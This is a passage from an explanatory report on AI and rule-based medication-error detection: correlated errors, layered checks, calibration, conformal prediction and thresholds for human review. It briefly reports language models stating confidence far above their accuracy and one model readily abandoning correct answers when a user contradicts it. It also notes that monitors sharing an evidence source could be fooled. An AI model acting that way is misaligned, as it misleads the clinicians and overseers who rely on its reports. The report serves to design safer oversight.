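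Rules can still fail without anyone noticing. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital software. One affected an alert that was supposed to appear for smokers who were not taking any medicine to help them quit. Varenicline tablets help people quit smoking, but in 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The hospital's software automatically added the spray to its list of anti-smoking drugs, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers found the fault by checking the list after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

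At another organisation, a rule against duplicate treatment did not compare drugs given by different routes, so a patient could receive one anticoagulant by mouth and another by injection without a warning. False alarms were easier to find than missing warnings because users complained about them. One clinician, told to monitor blood levels of the transplant drug cyclosporine, replied "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Once somebody finds a faulty rule, the fix is usually clear. A learned detector may gradually get worse as patients and prescribing habits change, with no single rule to correct.

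Rules also give the pharmacist a reason for each alert. In the anticoagulant system, a rule-based alert shows which rule the order broke, while an alert from the model shows the predicted probability that a pharmacist will need to intervene. Developers can show which inputs raised that probability, but those inputs may not be what is wrong with the dose.

The strongest case for rules is that they work from the first day on mistakes too rare or too dangerous to learn from examples. A hospital doesn't need to collect many cases of poisoning from daily methotrexate before it writes a rule to prevent more. Rules can also produce mostly useful alerts. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* reports that doctors revised 85% of the orders its rules flagged, almost the reverse of what Zwietering and colleagues found. The settings differ, but both systems used fixed rules, so the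 choice of rules probably explains part of the difference.

The best argument for learned detectors is that they can find unexpected errors with very few alerts. In the MedAware trial, the system analysed 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts, which led to 135 prescriptions being cancelled or changed. At that rate, a pharmacist with 1,000 orders a day would receive fewer than four alerts a day, and about half would lead to a change. *Better medicine through machine learning* reports a separate review by Schiff and colleagues, in which three-quarters of MedAware's alerts were valid according to the patients' charts, and three-quarters of those were clinically useful. These figures don't show how many errors the system missed.

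Language models are a newer kind of learned detector. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested them on 91 prescribing errors as an alternative to rules. A pharmacist working with the best model did better than either alone, but the pair still missed about four errors in ten. A hospital would be unwise to switch off its methotrexate rule on that evidence. It would do better to write rules for the dangerous mistakes it can specify and use learned detectors to look for the others.

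### Combining two detectors

Suppose a set of rules catches 80% of wrong doses and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. A learned detector catches 60% and raises a false alarm on 5%. If either may raise an alert, a wrong dose gets through only when both miss it, and a sound dose escapes a false alarm only when both pass it:

errors caught = 1 − (0.20 × 0.40) = 92%

false alarms = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%

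If an alert appears only when both detectors flag a dose, the system catches 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of errors and raises false alarms on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of sound doses. These results hold only if the detectors are independent.

If 20 of the day's 1,000 doses are wrong, the daily averages are as follows.

| The system alerts when | Wrong doses caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Total alerts | Precision |
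|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules fire | 16.0 | 98.0 | 114.0 | 14% |
| The learned detector fires | 12.0 | 49.0 | 61.0 | 20% |
| Either fires | 18.4 | 142.1 | 160.5 | 11% |
| Both fire | 9.6 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 66% |

The hospital can use different arrangements for different drugs. It could alert on methotrexate when either detector fires, because a missed error may be fatal, and on laxatives only when both do. It could also put cases flagged by both detectors at the top of the pharmacist's list.

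In the anticoagulant system, either part can raise an alert. Any order that breaks a rule gets a risk score of 1, and every other order gets the model's predicted probability. In tests at three hospitals, the system flagged all 120 orders that pharmacists judged to need intervention. But it flagged 522 of 1,880 orders in total, more than one in four, and Jeong and colleagues warn that the tests were short. Under this scoring, an order that breaks a minor rule ranks above one with a 95% predicted chance of error, so a hospital that copied this method should sort the alerts by the severity in its register.

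### Why two detectors may miss the same errors

Two detectors are independent if one is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the other misses it. Shared inputs break this assumption. Suppose that 3 of the 20 wrong doses result from a wrong weight in the patient's record. Both detectors read that weight, so both miss all three. The rules still catch 16 wrong doses and the learned detector still catches 12, but together they catch only about 16.7 instead of 18.4, even if their other misses are independent. The learned detector therefore adds roughly 44 false alarms a day and catches less than one wrong dose that the rules miss.

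At worst, the learned detector catches only errors that the rules also catch, and the total caught stays at 80%. Shared false alarms are a bigger problem when both detectors must agree. If every sound dose that sets off the learned detector also sets off the rules, false alarms rise from 0.5% to 5%, or from about 5 a day to 49.

A second language model isn't necessarily an independent check either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate second model may therefore catch more errors overall, but the mistakes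 it still makes may be more like the first model's.

Adding more models has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models supplied about as much information as 2.2 independent ones would. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one item. Using a different type of detector may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one automated judge of a different kind.

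A second model can still be worth having. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. Results from reviewing documents and code may also not apply to drug doses. A hospital should measure how often its own two detectors miss the same errors before it relies on the 92%.

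The evidence a checker reads may matter more than which model it uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a model acting as judge adds most when it reads evidence that the first model did not use. It cites a study of systems that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors involved a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, whereas the best method of counting the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

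Chemical plants apply a similar principle to automatic shutdowns. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant in which a faulty sensor can read 1.2 bar below the true reactor pressure. The ordinary controls use that reading, but the protective system uses the true pressure and first activates at 4.0 bar. If it relied on the faulty sensor, it wouldn't activate until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. A real plant can't read the true pressure directly, so its protective system would need a separate sensor.

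For the same reason, a check on AI advice should not depend on the model it checks. If the AI uses the wrong weight for a patient, it will calculate both the dose and its confidence from that weight, and the confidence may still be high. A check that uses the ward's own measurement of the patient's weight could catch the mistake. The hospital should also run its most important checks outside the supplier's software, because an update to that software could change both the advice and the check at once.

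### Judging the action separately from the diagnosis

An AI can identify a problem correctly and still recommend the wrong response. For example, it might recognise that a patient's kidneys are failing but still recommend the usual dose of digoxin. A hospital that tests only whether the AI identifies kidney failure will miss this dosing error.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for language models that advise on industrial processes. The test assesses a model's diagnosis separately from its proposed action, so a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling can still fail if its action relies on a suspect measurement or breaks a procedure. A model can also be right to recommend holding the process in a safe state when it can't identify the fault.

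The test distinguishes three levels of authority. An advisory model may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but it can't issue instructions for the plant to carry out. A supervised model may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. A model with constrained autonomy may propose actions within a predefined operating range, still subject to safety checks. The hospital's AI is closest to the supervised level, because it proposes a specific dose and waits for approval. A model can't expand its own authority by claiming that the situation requires it.

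Each proposal must pass five gates:

- The record of the proposal is complete and valid.
- The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- The model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
- The action is within the model's authority and follows the procedure.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

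A proposal that fails any gate gets no overall score. If the scores were averaged, excellent evidence and a clear explanation could make up for an action that the model had no authority to propose. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority, so a model isn't penalised for declining to guess. These answers are valid only where the plant's rules call for them, which should stop a model from passing by escalating everything.

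The gates could also supply rows for an alert register. The evaluator reports every check a proposal failed, so a pharmacist could learn that the kidney result was out of date instead of seeing a low overall score. But ADMITBench is a test to run before deployment, not a live alert system, and its August 2026 publication is a draft white paper. It covers two plant profiles, a reactor and a distillation column, both written by the same project. It reports no results for language models and no evidence on human users. Passing shows only that a proposal complied with the rules engineers wrote into the profile, and those rules may be wrong.

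*OperAItor* provides some evidence on whether such gates work. Two of the people behind ADMITBench wrote it, so it isn't an independent test. Language models tried to keep a simulated chemical plant running through 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which ended in a shutdown when no model intervened. The researchers compared unchecked actions with actions reviewed by a second call to the same model, by the first four gates, or by all five. The fifth gate used a simulation to predict an action's consequences. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown.

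| Model proposing the actions | No review | Same model as reviewer | First four gates | All five gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 | 9 |

The same-model reviewer worsened results in two of the five comparisons and helped slightly in one. That fits the concern about shared errors, although the experiment didn't measure whether the proposer and the reviewer made the same mistakes. The first four gates helped in three comparisons, most of all with the smallest model. But each scenario ran only once per arrangement, so differences of one or two shutdowns could be chance. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that the paperwork the gates require, and the feedback after a rejection, may have prompted the small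 model to make better proposals. The models were small, and they acted on the plant without a person approving each step, so the experiment can't show how well a pharmacist would use the same checks.

Adding the simulation also didn't consistently improve the results, even though it used an exact copy of the simulated plant. A hospital has no exact simulation of a patient, so it would have to predict the effect of a dose from general knowledge of the drug and whatever is in the patient's record.

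## Measuring how uncertain the model is

Two rows of the hospital's alert register depend on a measure of the model's uncertainty, one for low confidence in a warfarin dose and one for a patient unlike those in the training records. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, say such a measure should rank right answers above wrong ones and be well calibrated.

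A measure can be good at calibration or ranking without being good at both. If 95% of all doses are right and the model gives every dose a score of 95%, its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't help the pharmacist choose which doses to check. If every right dose scores 52% and every wrong one 51%, the ranking is perfect, but the scores don't show how often the model is right. Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

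### Checking and repairing a model's probabilities

A classifier chooses among fixed answers, such as a list of standard doses. It usually gives each answer a probability, and the highest probability serves as its confidence. This needs no extra computation because the model produces the probabilities anyway. The confidence figure mainly shows aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if similar patients in the training records received two different doses, the model divides its probability between those doses. According to Lahoti and colleagues, the figure doesn't capture epistemic uncertainty. It also doesn't reflect errors caused by the model being too simple, as when it fits a straight line to a curved relationship.

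To check calibration, the hospital collects 200 recommendations that the model gave at 90% confidence, and pharmacists establish the right dose for each. If the model is well calibrated, about 180 should be right. If only 150 are, accuracy in the sample is 75%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a sample of this size puts the true rate between about 69% and 81%. A hospital that escalates only recommendations below 85% confidence would not escalate any of the 200, including the 50 with wrong doses.

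Recalibration replaces the model's score with the rate that the hospital observed. Here are invented results for four groups of 200 doses.

| Model's confidence | Right, of 200 | Recalibrated confidence | Result with a threshold of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 192 | 96% | Goes through |
| 95% | 176 | 88% | Goes through |
| 90% | 150 | 75% | Escalated |
| 80% | 124 | 62% | Escalated |

The doses at 90% now go to the pharmacist. Developers often fit a smooth curve through such points, which takes fewer checked cases than calculating a separate figure for every group.

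Two common summaries of these results appear in most tests of AI confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. The gaps here are 3, 7, 15 and 18 percentage points, so the error is about 11 points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the group at 90%:

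before recalibration = (0.75 × 0.1²) + (0.25 × 0.9²) = 0.21

after recalibration = (0.75 × 0.25²) + (0.25 × 0.75²) = 0.19

The improvement is small because recalibration doesn't separate the 50 wrong doses from the 150 correct ones. All 200 now have a score of 75%, so the pharmacist has to review three correct doses for every wrong one.

The 75% figure may also be an average across very different kinds of patients. Perhaps 100 of the 200 patients were on general wards, where 90 doses were right, and the other 100 were in the kidney unit, where 60 were right. If kidney patients later make up three-quarters of the group, the model's accuracy for the group falls to (0.25 × 90%) + (0.75 × 60%) = 67.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. The hospital therefore has to repeat the recalibration when its mix of patients changes, as well as when the supplier changes the model.

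Recalibrating the scores separately for the general wards and the kidney unit would work better. The general-ward doses would score 90% and go through, while the kidney doses would score 60% and go to the pharmacist. But the hospital can do this only for groups it has thought to separate, and each group needs enough checked cases of its own.

### Disagreement between models and distance from the training data

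An ensemble is a set of models that developers train for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the records. The models learn nearly the same answer where the records contain many similar patients, but their answers tend to diverge where there are few, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Imagine two models that choose between 2 mg and 5 mg. For one patient, both models give each dose a probability of 50%. For another, one model gives 95% to 2 mg and the other gives 95% to 5 mg. The average is 50–50 for both patients, but the reasons differ. Entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, separates them:

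disagreement = entropy of the average − average entropy of the models

A 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95–5 split has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. Disagreement is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 for the ambiguous patient and about 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 for the patient on whom the models learned different answers.

Five models cost about five times as much to train and run as one. They can also all learn the same mistake from the records, such as underdosing anticoagulants.

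Distance from the training data is a more direct test of unfamiliarity. The Trust Score, an established method, divides the distance from the new case to the nearest group of training cases with a different answer by the distance to the nearest group with the model's answer. A high ratio supports the model's answer. But a patient at distances of 3 and 1 gets the same ratio as a patient at distances of 30 and 10, who is ten times further from both groups. To detect unfamiliar patients, the hospital also needs the plain distance to the nearest training cases.

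The calculation takes a manageable amount of computing power, but it needs the training records, which a supplier may not share. The result also depends on how developers define distance. If they record weight in grams and age in years, differences in weight will affect the distance far more than differences in age. Lahoti and colleagues warn that the Trust Score can become less reliable when each case has many inputs.

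A case can also look familiar and still mislead the model. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that has learned to identify military vehicles by their camouflage. A distance measure can flag a new camouflage pattern because it is far from the training images, but it can miss a familiar pattern on the wrong kind of vehicle. An analyst might still catch that mistake if the system shows which part of the image the classifier relied on.

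### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The steps below use 500 calibration cases and a target of at most 10% errors.

1. Collect 500 cases that the model did not train on, and establish the correct dose for each.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct dose. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly.
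3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 501 by 0.90, which gives 450.9, and round up. The 451st smallest score is the cut-off.
5. For a new patient, score every candidate dose in the same way and keep each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
6. Raise an alert if more than one dose survives.

If the cut-off is 0.80, the system keeps every dose with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 93% to 5 mg for a patient, the system keeps only that dose and no alert is needed. If the model gives 60% to 5 mg, 30% to 2.5 mg and 10% to 10 mg, the system keeps 5 mg and 2.5 mg, and the pharmacist has to choose between them. The system should also raise an alert if it keeps no dose, which can happen when the model spreads its probability over many doses.

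The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same mix as the 500, because the score of that patient's correct dose is then equally likely to fall at any of the 501 positions in the order. The chance that it falls among the first 451 is 451 ÷ 501, or just over 90%. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but with a poor model, more doses survive and the pharmacist gets more alerts.

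The 90% is an average over similar cases, so it can hide a group for which the method works badly. The method might keep the right dose for 95% of 900 patients on general wards but only 45% of 100 kidney patients, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The true figure also depends on which 500 cases the hospital happened to collect, and with a sample of that size it will usually lie between about 87% and 93%.

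Even with the 90% guarantee, more than 10% of the doses without an alert can be wrong. Out of 1,000 orders, 800 might have one surviving dose and raise no alert, while 200 have several. If the right dose survives in all 200, the 100 expected failures are all among the 800, so 12.5% of the doses without an alert are wrong.

The guarantee fails when new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases, for example after the hospital opens a new unit. It can also fail if the hospital keeps the old cut-off after a model update, calibrates only on orders that pharmacists chose to review, or labels some of the 500 cases wrongly.

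Conformal prediction takes almost no computing, but somebody has to establish those correct answers. A stricter target requires more of them, and for one error in 1,000 the hospital would need at least 999 cases. The method also doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because several doses may remain either when the case is ambiguous or when the model was trained on too few similar cases.

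### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

Many plant models predict a quantity instead of choosing from a list, so they express uncertainty as a range. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an advisory system for operators who transfer compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship. Hydrogen becomes flammable when it makes up about 4% of the air. Operators have minutes to act, but ordinary sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours.

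When a sensor first detects hydrogen, the system's seven neural networks use ten seconds of readings from 29 sensors to estimate how fast the gas is leaking. The system averages their estimates and uses the spread between them to measure uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range along with each prediction, then uses the estimated leak rate to forecast the hydrogen concentration at any point in the space over the next few moments. Operators see a map of the forecast and a map of its uncertainty.

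Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the system on 22 physical experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. When the system was given the true leak rate, its forecasts of concentration were off by 1.8 percentage points on average. When it used the networks' estimate of the leak rate instead, the error rose to 2.5 points, which is large relative to a limit of 4%.

The Gaussian process's 95% ranges contained 99% of readings and its 50% ranges contained 88%, so the ranges were wider than they needed to be. But the nearly 15,000 readings in this check came from only four test leaks, so they are much weaker evidence than that many independent readings would be. The 95% ranges were also almost 13 points wide on average. If they are as wide near the flammable limit, they will often not show whether the gas will be above or below it.

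Another version of the model had narrower ranges that often missed the true concentration when the leak was large. Flehmig and colleagues rejected it because operators who see a narrow but wrong range will trust the forecast when they shouldn't.

The chosen version is still weak on large leaks. The training data contained few leaks above 0.8 grams a second, and the networks severely underestimated those above 1 gram a second. The Gaussian process treats the estimated leak rate as exact, so its range doesn't include the error in that estimate. The system could therefore forecast too little hydrogen, with too narrow a range, when the leak is largest. A wide spread between the seven networks' estimates may reveal the problem, but the networks all learned from the same few large leaks and may make the same error.

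Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high, using a safety measure rather than holding back. As the forecast approaches the flammable limit, the system recommends slowing the transfer, turning on ventilation or starting the sprinklers, and the operator decides. This advice suits hydrogen transfers better than pharmacy. Slowing a transfer causes a delay, but withholding a dose can harm the patient, so a pharmacist often has no option that is safe by default.

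The emergency shutdown stays separate from the AI. It uses conventional logic to close the valves automatically when the sensors show that hydrogen has reached the flammable limit, whatever the forecast. Flehmig and colleagues keep it separate because a model trained on data can't meet the extremely low failure rates that safety functions require. An AI fault may cause an unnecessary precaution or a missed warning, but it can't prevent the shutdown. The separation isn't complete, because the AI receives copies of readings from the shutdown system's own sensors, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

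The study is a proof of concept. No operators used the system, and the channel is simpler than the space on a ship where a leak would collect.

### Signals from a language model

Language models need different measures because they write free text, and the same recommendation can be worded in many ways. They generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial suppliers don't give customers the token probabilities.

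Multiplying the token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of two tokens scores 90% and one of ten tokens scores 60%, even if both recommend the same dose. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but can hide doubt about the token that matters most. In a sentence of twenty tokens, the model might give 50% to the number of milligrams and 99% to every other token, for an average of about 96%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, adds that token probabilities mix doubt about wording with doubt about meaning, and can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

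A simpler approach is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any supplier's model, but it doesn't show the kind of uncertainty either. Wang and Zhang warn that the stated number may reflect a communication style learned in training instead of the model's real chance of being right. One variation asks for several possible answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%, so that the model has to compare alternatives.

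The system can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks each token, and measure how much the answers agree. Generating five answers takes roughly five times as much computation as generating one. Disagreement can come from an ambiguous case or an unfamiliar one.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, refines this by grouping the answers by meaning. A smaller language model checks whether the two answers in each pair imply each other, and groups those that do. Suppose seven of ten answers recommend 5 mg in different words, two recommend 2.5 mg and one recommends stopping the drug. The entropy of these three groups is about 1.2 bits. It would be 3.3 bits if the system counted each wording as a different answer, and zero if all ten answers meant the same thing.

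A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an answer. Developers train the probe on answers they have marked right or wrong. Running it takes little computation, and it can detect signs of error that don't appear in the text. However, it needs access to the model's internals, its score comes with no explanation, and it may work less well on subjects its training data didn't cover.

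### Tests on recent language models

A model's stated confidence is often far too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% stated confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the evidence for an answer was buried.

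Recalibration would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose confidence was between 90% and 100% for nearly all its answers. If the hospital replaced every score in that range with 82%, it would escalate almost every answer with an 85% threshold and almost none with an 80% threshold.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) tested 12 models on chemistry questions. Several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, stated an average confidence of 99% or 100% but were right between 56% and 72% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 stated an average confidence of 83.8%, which matched its accuracy. But the same model was underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions, so good calibration on one kind of question evidently doesn't guarantee it on another. *ConfidenceBench* also found that newer models were not always better calibrated, so a hospital can't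 assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much larger on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas a forecast of 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. Choosing problems this way exaggerates the gap, because it favours those on which the model overrates itself. An alert system makes a similar selection when it passes only the doses with the highest confidence.

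A pharmacist also cannot reliably test a recommendation by disputing it. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right, but was extremely prone to change its answer when a user contradicted it.

The most useful evidence for comparing signals comes from Wang and Zhang, who tested 24 methods on four models. They used 500 questions from each of four collections. When a method needed several answers to the same question, they usually generated five. The table shows AUROC for some of the methods, averaged over the three collections with free-text answers.

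| Signal | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Average of all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 73% | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| Stated confidence over several possible answers, asked once | 77% | 75% | 82% | 77% |
| Stated confidence, averaged over repeated answers | 81% | 82% | 79% | 81% |
| Agreement between the answer and the repeats | 80% | 79% | 75% | 78% |
| Semantic entropy | 77% | 78% | 72% | 76% |

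On average, repeated answers were worth the extra computation, especially when the system combined them with stated confidence. GPT-5-mini was an exception. Asking it once for several possible answers with probabilities ranked its answers better than semantic entropy did, with a fraction of the computation. Repetition can also worsen calibration. On questions about short passages, where GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, averaging over repeated answers raised the calibration error of its stated confidence from 1 to 11 percentage points. A few stray answers were probably enough to make the average confidence too low.

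*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of measuring uncertainty on five models, using questions on trivia, mathematics and programming. The two methods that performed best overall link answers with similar meanings and measure how tightly the whole set is connected. The ranking changed with the task and with whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The questions did not cover drug doses, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own medication orders before choosing a method.

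Even an AUROC of 82% leaves many mistakes. In nearly one comparison in five, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

### Errors made with confidence

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's main answer with 15 more answers to the same question, and counted an error as consistent if all 16 were wrong and meant the same thing. Among the Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

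They then tested how well different signals separated right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the range of AUROC across four open models and two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| The model's judgment of whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probe, tested on the kind of questions it learned from | 86–96% | 75–86% |
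| Probe, tested on a different collection | 86–92% | 69–79% |
| First probe combined with a probe on a second model | 89–98% | 81–93% |

Semantic entropy was one of the best signals for detecting inconsistent errors but was no better than guessing at detecting consistent ones. By definition, it is zero when all 16 answers have the same meaning, whether they are right or wrong. Probes detected consistent errors better, but still missed more of them than of the inconsistent errors, especially on unfamiliar questions.

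A probe on a second model helped because the two models often made different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. This is more encouraging than the 60% agreement Kim and colleagues found, but their figure covers only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, where two models can easily pick the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the errors of newer, more accurate models may overlap more.

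Models can make confident errors even on questions they know how to answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, selected questions that three small open models reliably answered correctly in a direct test, then changed the surrounding prompt until the models made mistakes. Between 9% and 43% of these mistakes came with high certainty. Some methods that reduced errors well on average failed more often on these high-certainty mistakes, and a probe trained specifically to find them improved on general methods by only 1% to 5%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found that the same confident errors recurred in different settings. A model might therefore give the right methotrexate schedule in a test but confidently give a daily dose when the order is worded differently.

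Changing the threshold can't solve this. If the model repeats 8 of the day's 20 wrong doses in every answer, a check on agreement can catch at most the other 12. To catch those 8 as well, the hospital would have to escalate every dose on which the model's answers all agree, including most of the correct ones. The 8 need a separate check, such as the fixed rule against daily methotrexate.

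## Setting the threshold for human review

Once a hospital can measure how uncertain its AI is, it has to decide how much uncertainty justifies a review. Weighing the resources a review takes against the harm from the errors it would prevent gives a better threshold than a round number such as 90%, which is hard to defend.

### Weighing a review against an error

Suppose a review costs c, and a wrong dose that nobody corrects costs C, including the harm to the patient. If the model has a probability p of being right, the hospital is choosing between two costs:

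expected cost without a review = (1 − p) × C

cost of a review = c

The review is worthwhile when it costs less than the error it may prevent, so the hospital should escalate the dose when:

p < 1 − c/C

If a review takes $10 of a pharmacist's time and an uncorrected error costs $200 on average, C is 20c and the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. At exactly 95% confidence, one dose in twenty is wrong, so the hospital would spend $200 on twenty reviews to prevent one $200 error.

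This rule is old, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls it the standard cost-loss model. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that, if the confidence scores are calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower expected cost.

The threshold depends heavily on the drug. Here are some invented costs for the hospital.

| Dose | Cost of an uncorrected error | Escalate below |
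|---|---|---|
| Laxative after surgery | 2c | 50% |
| Warfarin | 20c | 95% |
| Digoxin for a frail patient | 200c | 99.5% |
| Methotrexate | 1,000c | 99.9% |

If the hospital used a 95% threshold for every drug, its pharmacist would review many laxative doses unnecessarily and let through digoxin doses that needed review.

The threshold can also depend on what the model recommends. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In its main scenario, missing a warm day is weighted as heavily as 100 reviews, but a false alarm only as heavily as three. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction that the river is cool enough needs review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, whereas a prediction that it is too warm needs review only above 33%. Similarly, a hospital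 that thinks a stroke would be worse than a bleed might set a lower threshold for reviewing advice to stop an anticoagulant than advice to continue it.

Very high thresholds are hard to use because the hospital can't easily check that advice given with 99.9% confidence is right 99.9% of the time. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below one in 1,000. At six minutes a case, checking them would take about 300 hours. For methotrexate, a fixed rule is more dependable than a threshold the hospital doesn't have time to verify.

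The river study also had trouble with low risks, and it shows that a score can rank cases better yet lead to worse decisions. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error. It separated right predictions from wrong ones slightly better than plain confidence did (an AUROC of 88.9% against 86.9%), but its decisions led to a greater loss, equivalent to 0.57 reviews a day against 0.42. The model had to identify risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 examples, and it escalated 44% of days, compared with 31% for plain confidence.

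Overconfidence causes too few reviews. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) simulated a small model that hands difficult problems to a larger one. When 30% of the small model's failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed off problems less often, in 37% of cases instead of 47%, although it needed help just as much.

### When the reviewer misses errors

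The rule so far depends on a reviewer who corrects every wrong dose. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly makes this assumption to simplify its analysis. Real reviewers miss some errors, as the pill-bottle trial showed.

The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations sent for review that the reviewer corrects. The following extension of the rule is original here and doesn't come from a published source. A review now costs c plus the expected cost of the errors that survive it:

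cost of a review = c + (1 − p) × (1 − h) × C

Setting this against the cost of no review, (1 − p) × C, gives a new rule. Escalate when:

p < 1 − c/(hC)

With a catch rate of 60% and C = 20c, the threshold is 1 − 1/12, or 91.7%. At that confidence, one dose in twelve is wrong and the pharmacist corrects 60% of the wrong ones, so it still takes an average of twenty reviews to make one correction.

The extension assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated and that c and C are the same for every dose under one threshold. It also assumes that the catch rate is the same for every dose and at every hour, although in practice it is likely to fall as alerts multiply. Finally, it assumes that the pharmacist never replaces a sound dose with a wrong one. This last assumption matters because most of the doses the pharmacist reviews are sound. If the pharmacist makes this mistake on one sound dose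 in 100, the threshold drops from 91.7% to about 90.2%.

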